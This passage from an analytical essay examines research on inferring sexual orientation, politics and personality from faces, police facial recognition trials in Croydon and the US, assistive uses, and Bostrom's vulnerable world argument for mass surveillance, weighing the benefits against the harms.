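Each of these percentages is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen gay person higher than a randomly chosen straight person of the same sex, not the share of people it labels correctly. A coin toss would achieve 50 per cent. Outside the laboratory nobody supplies such pairs, and straight people greatly outnumber gay people. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in 2022, therefore gives an example in which the software ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by score.

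| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight | Share who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% |
| All 1,000 | 70 | 930 | 7% |

Labelling as gay the hundred men the software ranked most likely to be gay would produce 76 errors, because 53 of them were straight and 23 gay men were ranked lower. Calling everybody straight would produce only 70. This comparison, which critics have used to dismiss the result, is a poor measure of the danger. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality would find a list useful if nearly half the men on it were gay, instead of 7 per cent. They might interrogate all hundred, so the software's mistakes would harm the 53 straight men too.

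### The face or the photograph?

Wang and Kosinski found that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, with narrower jaws and longer noses, and that lesbians' faces were slightly more masculine. They noted that this fits the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They also reported differences that have nothing to do with hormones, such as lesbians wearing less eye make-up and straight men wearing baseball caps more often.

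In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the average straight woman in the composite pictures seems to be wearing eyeshadow. According to Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, they also found that eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and habits could distinguish lesbians from straight women with a score of 70 per cent, about as well as the software did from one photograph. The apparent shape of a face also depends partly on the camera angle. A selfie taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, so straight men will appear to have larger jaws if they hold their phones lower than gay men do.

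Leuner's master's thesis tested these explanations on 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. (Leuner gives the number of people shown as 10,372, but the table in the thesis adds up to 15,431.) The software again predicted sexual orientation better than chance, scoring 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women from a single photograph. Beards, glasses and camera angle explained little of this result. When Leuner balanced the men's photographs so that equal shares of gay and straight men had beards, the score hardly changed, and balancing for glasses had no larger effect. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation.

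Leuner then blurred each photograph into 25 coloured squares. The software scored 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women, about the same as a separate model that used only the positions of the facial features. Twenty-five squares retain almost nothing of the shape of a nose, so the software must have been using colour and brightness. The outline of the face was one of the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's. That is hard to explain if hormones shape gay people's faces in the same way everywhere, although Leuner's sample also differed in race and nationality.

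Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further and covered the faces. A thin border of background was enough to predict sexual orientation better than chance, and so was the average brightness of red, green and blue. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. People on a dating site choose their photographs to attract a particular audience.

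Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The studies did replicate the prediction, but they weaken the claim that it comes from facial structure. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, an anonymous critic separately challenges the original figures, reporting scores below 57 per cent from the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared. Gelman had not checked the analysis, so the allegation remains unverified. The two replications used photographs collected independently of that data.

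Kosinski and Wang have a good answer to critics who attribute the study's findings entirely to grooming. A gay man is no safer if the lighting in his photo reveals his orientation than if his jaw does. The confound defeats a theory linking facial structure to sexual orientation, but it does much less to weaken the warning that photographs can expose gay people.

### Politics in a laboratory

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation from Naturalistic Facial Images*, applied a similar method to more than a million people from Facebook and a dating website. Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative, the software correctly identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for human judges. Its accuracy fell to 69 per cent when the two people matched on age, gender and ethnicity, so these explained a little of the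 result. But people had again chosen their own photographs.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and standard poses, which removed most of their choice about how they appeared. After the researchers allowed for age, gender and ethnicity, the facial recognition software's predictions correlated with people's political views at 0.22, and human judges did almost as well at 0.21. If both the predictions and the views follow a bell curve, the software would place someone on the correct side of the political middle about 57 per cent of the time.

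This is the best evidence in these studies that faces themselves carry some information about a trait. The signal is small and may not be innate. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which might reflect weight or other effects of how they live. The software's advantage over human judges nearly disappeared once the people photographed could no longer choose how to present themselves, which suggests that much of its success in 2021 came from those choices.

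### Models that decline to guess

General-purpose models have learned to associate faces with character traits without anyone setting out to build a trait classifier. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested image models from OpenAI and Google on 1,002 artificial faces. When asked whether the person in a picture was gay, both models consistently refused to answer. But when asked to make the same sort of face "look" gay or straight, Google's model almost always complied, and OpenAI's complied with 70 to 83 per cent of requests, depending on the collection of faces.

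In a pilot, the models sometimes added a partner or a rainbow flag to indicate sexual orientation, so the researchers forbade extra people and symbols. Separate classifiers trained to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones were then right 83 to 88 per cent of the time. They did no better than chance at telling two batches of "gay" edits apart, so the difference came from the request. The models also complied with more than 97 per cent of requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. When the researchers had models write character sketches from the edited pictures, without mentioning the edits, the sketches of "gay" faces more often gave the person a job in fashion or theatre.

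The faces were artificial and the differences between them came from the models, so none of this is evidence about what gay people or criminals look like. The models have learned stereotypes from pictures and text, and a rule against answering one question does not remove them. A company could truthfully say that it had never built software to detect sexual orientation while selling a model that reproduces a stereotype of it on request.

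### A warning or an advertisement?

Kosinski and Wang say their results disturbed them and that they hesitated to publish. They went ahead because governments and companies were already using software to infer intimate traits from faces, and the people at risk deserved to know. They argue that they gave attackers nothing new because they used only standard tools. They cite as a precedent Kosinski's 2013 paper, which showed that Facebook "Likes" reveal private traits. By their account, Facebook stopped displaying Likes publicly within weeks.

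The objection that publication gives the method to people who would misuse it is not very persuasive here, because a competent programmer could have combined a public face recognition network with a basic statistical model without reading the paper.

A more serious objection is that publication also lends credibility to the idea of reading character from faces. Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) describes Faception, an Israeli company that advertised software to spot terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law warned that papers in respectable journals might bolster such claims. When Undark asked Faception's chief executive about the science, he supplied several academic studies on subjects such as facial symmetry and personality, but none directly addressed what the company was selling. A government that believes in a useless test can still imprison people because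 of it, and Todorov, according to Leuner, feared that mere talk of reading character from faces might encourage repressive governments to try it.

Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Undark he would rather academics did such work openly than have a company do it and sell the result to the police. Later events partly support him. Leuner and Dawei Wang could test the claim about sexual orientation because Wang and Kosinski had explained their methods, whereas Faception would not say how its software worked or what data it was trained on. But openness does the most good when the researcher is examining a claim that somebody is already selling. An academic who is first to announce that a stigmatised trait shows in the face creates a new claim that others have to refute.

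The warning defence also depends on whether people can act on the warning. Facebook could hide Likes by changing a setting, but nobody can hide faces that way. Dawei Wang found that covering or blurring a picture does not reliably hide the signal, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protection. Kosinski and Wang themselves doubt that any law can guarantee privacy, and hope instead for a more tolerant society. That hope offers little to gay men in the six countries that, by Datta and colleagues' count, punish same-sex activity with death.

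A warning should at least avoid promoting the thing it warns about. Kosinski and Wang compare their result to the accuracy of mammograms, which makes it sound like a diagnostic test. Kosinski told Undark that for a country wanting to expose gay people, "it's just a great pre-screening tool". He meant this as a warning, but a vendor could use it as advertising. Kosinski and Wang could have shown that profile pictures leak information without comparing their software to medical tests or suggesting that the differences originate in the womb. Wu and Zhang cannot defend their work as a warning, since they give curiosity as their motive.

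### Revived pseudoscience

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson (2022) reject the whole field, which they define as the use of computers to infer or create hierarchies of people's body composition, protected status, character, capabilities or future social outcomes from their bodies or behaviour. They call many current products "the automation of the caliper", a phrase that recalls nineteenth-century skull measurement. They want lawmakers to abolish the practice as oppressive and unjust, and propose declaring it unfair and deceptive in itself under consumer law, prohibiting it in biometric privacy laws and banning it from places open to the public.

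Stark and Hutson also write that these technologies are no better at prediction than random number generators or hand-coded scores. The comparison with random number generators is wrong for sexual orientation and politics, which researchers have repeatedly predicted better than chance. If a ban rests on that claim, vendors can rebut it with a single correlation. Their definition of these technologies is also very wide and, taken literally, would include a clinic's estimate of body fat from a scan. But their proposal to treat such products as unfair as well as deceptive is sound, because a practice can be unfair even when the seller's claims about it are true.

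*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) argues that machine learning makes old physiognomic claims look objective, and that the faults in the research contribute to the social harm. Datta and colleagues cite the paper for the point that apparent success in predicting traits from faces often reflects cultural habits of self-presentation rather than biology. The McGill essay, which draws on a similar critique, adds that researchers who test 18 personality factors on a small sample can expect the software to do well on a few of them by chance. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one is about 60 per cent.

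The essay also describes a study that claimed to recognise autism, but whose sample pictures of autistic people seemed to show men with a chromosomal condition such as Down's syndrome, which does affect the face. The essay's author also tried a face-reading app, which compared him to a steady, guarded bear. When he took another picture, this time smiling, it compared him to a horse.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest ways to avoid such errors. Journals could refuse any paper in which all the pictures with one label come from one source and all those with the other label come from another. A better study of criminality would compare identical twins, only one of whom had a conviction. These standards would eliminate much of the research that Andrews, Smart and Birhane criticise, but not Kosinski's laboratory study. Critics would need an objection to that study other than "pseudoscience".

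### When the correlation is real

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, come closest to finding a correlation that employers might want to use. They used software to estimate five standard personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 people with MBAs. The estimates helped predict the rank of a graduate's business school, their pay and their seniority about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. The researchers warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them.

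Such a correlation could arise without the software measuring personality. If employers prefer people who look confident, those people will earn more whether or not they are confident. The software would then have learned what employers like, and a company that used it to select applicants would repeat other companies' prejudices. People also choose their LinkedIn photographs, and someone with money can pay for a better one.

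Suppose, though, that the face score does measure conscientiousness, with the same correlation of 0.22 that Kosinski's laboratory study found for politics. A company that hires thousands of people might profit from rejecting every applicant in the lower half of the scores, because it would gain a little on each decision. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would reject about 43 per cent of the applicants who were more conscientious than average, compared with 50 per cent if it tossed a coin. Each of them would lose a job because people with similar scores are, on average, less conscientious.

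Generalising can't be wrong in itself, because insurers, doctors and examiners all do it. An exam also misjudges some candidates, but they can study for it, and their mark depends on something they did. An applicant rejected for her face score could change it only by changing her face. She could not usefully appeal either, because the company might agree that she is conscientious but reply that people who look like her usually aren't. If most employers used the same software, they would reject the same people. Those people's careers would suffer, which would strengthen the correlation between face scores and career success and appear to confirm the software's predictions.

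Employers have little excuse for guessing an applicant's ability from a face when they can observe it by asking for a sample of the work. A defender can answer that interviewers already judge faces, inconsistently and without keeping records, and that a tested score might be fairer. That would be a reason to prefer the software if employers had to choose between the two, but work samples give them another option.

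A correct inference about sexual orientation, like one about hidden feelings, also does harm, because a gay man whom the software identifies can no longer decide whom to tell. The same is true of political views in any country where some views are dangerous to hold. In these cases, trying to infer the trait can be wrong even if the inference is correct and based on good statistical evidence.

Whether the research is legitimate therefore depends heavily on what the researcher is trying to find out. Todorov predicts which faces strangers will think trustworthy, without claiming that the strangers are right. Studies like Dawei Wang's show what can be inferred from a photograph and why. Guenzel and colleagues' data could help show whether employers pay people for their looks, in which case the correlation would be evidence of bias among employers rather than a basis for scoring applicants. Such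 research can protect people from being judged by their faces. Training a new classifier for criminality or sexual orientation is much harder to justify, because its most obvious users are people who want to judge others this way.

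## What good would be lost if they were never built?

Some people would be worse off without these systems. Police might never find a woman's attacker, and a blind man might not know who had come into the room. A fair decision about whether to build the systems has to count such losses. A witness in Canadian parliamentary proceedings published by openparliament.ca was wary of comparing facial recognition with a perfectly accurate and unbiased system, because nobody can offer one. Existing ways of identifying people also involve errors and bias, so the useful comparison is with what police, carers and families would otherwise do.

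### Arrests in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from cameras fixed to street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, instead of from vans. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, or roughly one for every 2,700 of the about 470,000 people who walked past. The force reports one false alert, after which officers quickly let the person go.

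This result is good even as a share of alerts. If alerts led to all 173 arrests, more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct, compared with 53 per cent in the invented crowd of 50,000 described earlier. Outsiders can't yet check the figure. *England*, an article by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, noted in mid-2026 that the force had not released its full evaluation.

Some of the arrests would probably have happened anyway. But one woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years in connection with an assault in 2004, and she very likely would not have been arrested without the camera. Another suspect was wanted for a rape committed the previous November. Detectives might have found him by ordinary means within a few months, but catching a suspected rapist even a month earlier is a serious benefit.

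How often facial recognition leads to an arrest also varies. Statewatch reports that police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for every 18,800 scans. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their orders or notification requirements. The other 79 were apparently allowed to be there. Many people would think those checks worthwhile, but stopping someone after an accurate match does not always solve a crime.

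### What the fall in crime shows

The Metropolitan Police also report that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell 21 per cent. The force's lead for live facial recognition presented the overall fall as evidence of what the technology can do, and the Home Office repeated both figures when it announced new legislation in November.

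A before-and-after comparison can show that crime fell, but not how much of the fall the cameras caused, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. An arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 101 hours, a little over 2 per cent of the six months. They could have caused most of the fall only if the arrests took very active offenders off the streets, or if offenders stayed away because they couldn't tell when the cameras were on, both of which are possible.

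The fall in crime has other possible explanations. Officers were on the street during every operation, and their presence alone may have deterred crime. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an economics thesis from the University of Virginia, cites a study in which police protection reduced car theft by about 75 per cent. Crime may also have been falling across the city. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that London had its lowest murder rate on record in 2025, which the commissioner attributed partly to detective work and action against organised crime. Finally, the force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot. Peaks in crime are partly due to chance, so a place chosen at its worst will often improve even if nobody does anything.

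The comparison could hide a benefit, because the technology may already have been in use in the year before the pilot. The force says it chose Croydon partly because earlier deployments there had succeeded. The 21 per cent figure, however, could exaggerate the benefit. The force describes it as the biggest reduction, and the category of crime that falls furthest has usually fallen partly by chance.

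A control area, meaning a similar place without the cameras, would remove some of these doubts. The analyst subtracts the change there from the change in Croydon:

effect = (Croydon after − Croydon before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that recorded crimes fell from 1,000 to 895 in Croydon and from 1,000 to 920 on a comparable high street elsewhere. The estimated effect of the cameras would be −105 − (−80) = −25, a fall of 2.5 per cent instead of 10.5. The true effect could be larger or smaller. Choosing at random which of several high streets got the cameras would give a more reliable estimate, because police could not then favour places where crime was about to fall. British forces have run live trials for a decade without settling whether the cameras reduce crime, and the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild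 West’* reports research that found that such trials lacked rigorous oversight.

### Studies with a comparison group

The most favourable controlled study covers 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a summary from a German crime-prevention organisation, the researchers made use of the different years in which police forces adopted facial recognition. They found that adoption reduced homicide and felony violence, with larger reductions in cities that adopted early. They found no sign that it contributed to over-policing or racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

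This method accounts for lasting differences between cities and for anything that affects every city in the same year, but not for other changes a police force made at about the same time, such as buying number-plate readers or hiring more detectives. The date of adoption can also be wrong. Taliaferro recounts that Boston said it had never used facial recognition, although documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union recorded many uses by its detectives. In some departments, even the leaders did not know their officers were using it.

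Taliaferro therefore studied bans, which have definite dates. Eight municipalities in Massachusetts banned facial recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. If the technology prevents crime, crime should rise there after the bans compared with other places. For most offences, Taliaferro found no statistically significant change. Property damage rose, which suggests the technology had been deterring vandals, but vehicle theft fell. When a researcher tests many kinds of crime, one or two such results can easily arise by chance. A ban would also change little in a town whose police had hardly used the software, or could still ask another agency to run a search.

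Taliaferro concludes that any benefits do not outweigh the harms to society. This conclusion goes further than the data because it depends on how harmful one considers surveillance to be, which Taliaferro admits is difficult to calculate.

Chicago police began using facial recognition in 2013. A thesis by Gao found that its use there was associated with less vehicle theft, the opposite of the Massachusetts result. Gao found no correlation with seven other kinds of crime, including robbery and homicide. Because the thesis covers only one city, many other things could explain either finding.

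The study of 268 cities deserves the most weight of these because of its size and design. Its results make it plausible that facial recognition reduces serious violence, and even a small reduction in homicide would save many lives. But American police in those years mostly used it after a crime to search for a suspect's photograph, so the study is better evidence for that practice than for scanning crowds. It also doesn't show that police need a database of everybody's face instead of their own custody photographs.

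### Missing children and dead soldiers

Companies often mention missing children when they defend the technology. In 2018, police in Delhi compared photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with pictures of missing children, and reported nearly 3,000 matches within four days. Later that year they told the city's High Court that the software's accuracy was about 2 per cent. The number of children who went home would be a much better measure of success than the number of matches. The idea is still a good one, because a search like this needs photographs of missing children and of children in care, not cameras in the street, and a social worker can check each match before telling a family.

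Identifying the dead can require a very large collection of photographs. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian officials used Clearview AI's database of photographs from the web to identify dead Russian soldiers. By April they had reported more than 8,600 face searches on dead or captured soldiers and had contacted the families of 582 of the dead. Those families might otherwise have waited months for news. Some also received photographs of the body, and the messages were partly meant to turn Russians against the war.

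Clearview could do this only because it had collected images of people's faces without their consent. Death changes a face, so investigators generally prefer fingerprints, dental records or DNA, but Ukraine had no access to those records for Russian soldiers. This case is harder for opponents of such databases to answer than the Croydon arrests, because a smaller database would not have worked. But the situation is rare, and the danger of keeping such a collection is permanent.

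### Help with recognising people and expressions

Sighted people recognise their friends without asking permission, and blind people could reasonably want the same ability. Microsoft's free app Seeing AI lets a blind user photograph friends and colleagues, and tells the user when one of them appears. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see faces but have trouble recognising even close relatives, and could use a similar aid. Such an aid needs a database of perhaps fifty people who have agreed to be in it, and can treat everybody else as unknown. It must briefly analyse strangers' faces to do this, but it doesn't need to keep the results.

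The evidence for an aid that names a blind user's friends can be simpler than that for a crime policy, because the user soon learns from the friend's reply whether the name was right. An aid that named every passer-by would need something like Clearview's database and would give its user a power that sighted people don't have.

Aids that label expressions need more testing, since the user cannot check the answer as easily. In 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University published a randomised trial of software for Google Glass, glasses with a small camera and display. The software gave autistic children a label for the emotion it detected in the face in front of them. All 71 children in the trial, aged 6 to 12, continued their usual therapy. Those assigned to the glasses also used them at home with their families for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks.

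On a standard scale of social skills, the children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others. The scale has an average of 100 and most children score between 85 and 115, so the gain was modest but worth having. The three other main measures also improved, but not by enough to rule out chance. Parents answered the questions on the social skills scale, and they knew whether their child had used the glasses, which may have made their answers more hopeful. Google stopped selling Glass in 2023, so any later version would need different hardware.

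The objection about construct validity largely does not apply to this use, because the software has learned to predict roughly what the child wants to know, which is how other people would read an expression. The child should also learn that the software's reading may be wrong.

People with advanced dementia often cannot say that they are in pain, so carers may leave it untreated. PainChek, an Australian app, uses a phone's camera to look for facial movements associated with pain, and asks the carer about the person's voice, movement and behaviour. Its developers tested it against a scale on which nurses score the signs they can see. An app that agrees with nurses is valuable if it helps less experienced carers notice what a nurse would, but that agreement cannot show that the app detects pain nurses miss. The app could do harm if a carer takes a low score as proof that someone is comfortable.

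A driver-monitoring camera can detect whether a driver's eyes have closed or turned away from the road without having to identify the driver or infer their emotions. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers, though some systems use steering movements instead of a camera. If these systems also claimed to detect anger, they would have the problems of emotion inference without being any better at warning drowsy drivers.

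Many of the hoped-for benefits of emotion inference are less well supported. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022) suggest in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* that it could improve relations between patients and doctors, help companies find distressed workers and save many lives during pandemics. Much of their evidence shows that emotions matter, such as studies in which anger made people drive worse. Monitoring would help only if the software could detect the anger and somebody could respond in a way that made the road safer. A warning to calm down could easily make an angry driver more dangerous. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that training labels usually record the emotion observers perceive, so most of the benefits they hope for lack a reliable way to measure what people feel.

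### Benthall's test

Stark approvingly quotes Sebastian Benthall's rule that nobody should build a machine-learning system for a decision if a better method exists that doesn't use machine learning. The table applies this rule to the uses described above.

| Use | Must it identify strangers? | What people could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wanted people with live cameras | Yes, after scanning everyone who passes | Detective work and visits to known addresses |
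| Naming an unknown dead person | Yes | Fingerprints, dental records or DNA, where records exist |
| Finding missing children in care homes | Yes, but only among children in care | Shared registers and DNA tests |
| Telling a blind or face-blind user who is present | No, only people the user has enrolled | Listening for a voice, or asking |
| Teaching autistic children about expressions | No | Lessons with a parent or therapist |
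| Assessing pain in people who cannot speak | No | Observation by a trained carer |
| Warning drowsy drivers | No | Rest breaks and steering-based warnings |

*Better* could mean more accurate, cheaper or less intrusive, and the rule gives different answers depending on which is meant. The answer also depends on who decides. Asking "who's there?" is a good method from a sighted person's point of view, but a blind man who has to ask it in every meeting may disagree. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor (2022) recommends asking people what they want before assuming that machine learning is the answer, and accepts that the right decision may be to refuse to develop it.

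A better method may also exist but be unavailable. A trained nurse who knows a patient well is probably a better judge of pain than an app, but a care home may have no such nurse on duty at night. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which has a section on when not to build, points out that public policy or more funding would solve some problems better than a model. In the care home, that means hiring nurses. Until someone pays for them, the app may be the best available option, although a manager could use it as an excuse not to hire anyone.

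Benthall's test doesn't rule out police searches. When detectives have a clear picture of an attacker and no other lead, searching custody photographs may be the best method they have. Ordinary police work had failed for two decades to find the woman arrested in Croydon. But the test compares only ways of making a particular decision, so a system can pass it and still do unacceptable damage elsewhere, for example by destroying the obscurity of people the police have no reason to look for.

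### A right to develop

Critics of facial recognition also have uses for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants to ban all government use of the technology but opposes a ban on private use. It defends a "human right to control technology", which includes developing technology as well as being free from other people's use of it. In EFF's experience, governments that take a technology away from the public often serve the strong against the weak. For similar reasons, it has resisted attempts to weaken encryption and supported people arrested for filming the police.

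EFF's main examples of useful work that a ban on private use would prevent are tests of bias. It argues that such a ban would have outlawed both Buolamwini and Gebru's study and the test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched members of Congress to arrest photographs. The ban would also stop a café owner from demonstrating facial recognition on a volunteer to win support for banning police use. EFF therefore supported Portland's ban on government use but not its ban on private use in shops and other places open to the public.

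This is a good argument against a ban in one city, because the software would still exist elsewhere and residents would lose a way of examining it. It is a much weaker argument for building the software in the first place, since nobody would need to audit a system that did not exist. Legislators could also ban commercial use while exempting audits and demonstrations. EFF could reply that officials would then decide who counts as an auditor, and might refuse their own critics.

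The comparison with encryption is also imperfect, because people encrypt messages to protect themselves but usually run facial recognition on somebody else. EFF addresses this by proposing strict rules for private users, who could not collect a template of anyone's face without prior written consent, sell it, or keep it after it had served its purpose. People could sue violators. No company could assemble Clearview's database under these rules. Applied literally, the consent rule might also have prohibited the test on members of Congress, unless EFF's proposed exemption for newsworthy information covered it.

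EFF's phone-lock example also complicates Benthall's test. EFF says passwords protect a phone better than face recognition does, but without face recognition some people might not lock their phones at all. A more secure method can therefore protect people less if they won't use it.

### Surveillance against catastrophe

The largest benefit anyone has suggested for surveillance is the survival of civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made such a bomb with glass, metal and a battery.

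Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, and no global institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

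The argument for surveillance concerns discoveries that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction:

1. Someone may discover an easy way to cause it, using materials that are available everywhere.
2. Other people will learn or rediscover the method, so secrecy will only delay its spread.
3. Some of those people will want to use it, and no punishment will deter them.
4. States can then prevent disaster only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.
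5. Such a system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack.
6. There is therefore a reason to build the capacity in advance.

Bostrom illustrates the fourth step with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions, and it uploads encrypted video and sound. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. If they detect something suspicious, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1 per cent of world output, and might save money overall by reducing spending on crime. The total for eight billion people would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

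The system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or at least 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed, and each might destroy a city. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag 80,000, or about ten for every plotter it caught. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

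The surveillance Bostrom describes doesn't require facial recognition. The authorities would already know who was wearing each tag, and the algorithms would detect dangerous actions rather than identify faces. Bostrom also suggests hiding faces until investigators need them. Cameras on a high street would miss someone making a weapon in a kitchen, and emotion inference is far too inaccurate to find one plotter in a million people. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument and still think that the products now on sale are the wrong ones to build.

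### Bostrom's warning and the replies

Bostrom gives a pro tanto reason to build the system, one that other reasons may outweigh, but he does not claim that the world should build it, and he says almost nothing about how strong those other reasons are. He does warn that the system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". One possible safeguard is to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use it. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

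A simplified calculation shows where people disagree. Let *p* be the probability that such a discovery occurs, *r* the chance that surveillance would then prevent the disaster, and *D* the harm of the disaster. Let *t* be the additional probability of lasting tyranny that the system creates, and *T* the harm of that tyranny. Leaving aside the cost and the everyday loss of privacy, the system is worth building only if

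p × r × D > t × T

If the disaster and the tyranny would be equally bad, the question is whether *p* × *r* exceeds *t*. Bostrom gives reasons to think that *p* is above zero but doesn't estimate any of these quantities. The fifth step also increases *t*, because a system built decades before it is needed gives many governments the chance to misuse it, and if the discovery never comes, people would bear that risk for nothing.

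In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply published in the same journal as Bostrom's paper, Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father and the state persecutes her. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so a state that watched everyone to stop such people might produce more of them. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the calculation above shows why even a small effect would matter. If surveillance doubled the number of such people from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would miss 160 instead of 80.

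Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones, whereas Bostrom mostly treats invention as a random draw. Mapping would be less intrusive than watching everybody, and Ćirković presents it as an addition to Bostrom's framework, not a refutation. But an attacker could also use a good map to find the dangerous technologies.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would act in humanity's name. They write mainly about a related proposal by Nathan Sears, and warn that "humanity" conceals unequal groups with different interests, so a global security elite might pass off its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a direct, looming threat from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when it passes, but powers against the risk of unknown future inventions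 would have no such end point. Bostrom could answer that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But he also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on the rest of the world, which is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

Another reply, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022), relaxes Bostrom's assumptions one by one and concludes that ubiquitous worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Defences might also weaken the fourth step. Vaccines, protective equipment and better air filters could make an engineered disease much less deadly without anyone watching the people who might release it. They would not help against the imaginary bomb made of glass and metal, so how much they weaken the argument depends on which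 discovery comes first.

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in any case. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work with them, and have a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would address only some of the possible disasters, but they are available now. Someone who fears an engineered plague can support all of them without supporting street cameras that recognise people.

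## Are developers responsible for what others do?

Software that tells a blind man which friend has entered the room can also help police identify people at a demonstration. This is an example of the dual-use problem, in which the same research or technology can serve both good and harmful ends, and its creator often can't control which. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the algorithms people use to tag friends in photographs could also help governments repress people. A developer who never runs a search may feel that only the people who do are to blame.

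Whether developers are responsible for harm that others do with their systems usually depends on four factors: whether the developers' work helped cause the harm (causal contribution), whether a reasonable person in their position would have expected it (foreseeability), whether they intended it, and whether safeguards available at a reasonable cost would have reduced it.

Someone can be to blame without intending harm. If a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man she knows is about to burgle a house, she is knowingly contributing to his crime, which makes her complicit even if she only wants the money. If she sells one to an ordinary customer who later decides to burgle a house with it, she has only made the burglary possible.

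In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones created an algorithm that finds faces by sliding simple patterns of light and dark across an image. According to Leslie, it was still in wide use almost twenty years later. A camera that identifies passers-by has to detect their faces first, so work like this contributed to surveillance as well as to cameras that focus on faces. Viola and Jones could have foreseen that somebody would misuse face detection, but only as a crowbar manufacturer can foresee burglaries. An engineer who adapts a detector for a police force that she knows arrests dissidents is more like a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to someone he knows is planning a burglary. Most research falls between these cases.

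### From papers to patents

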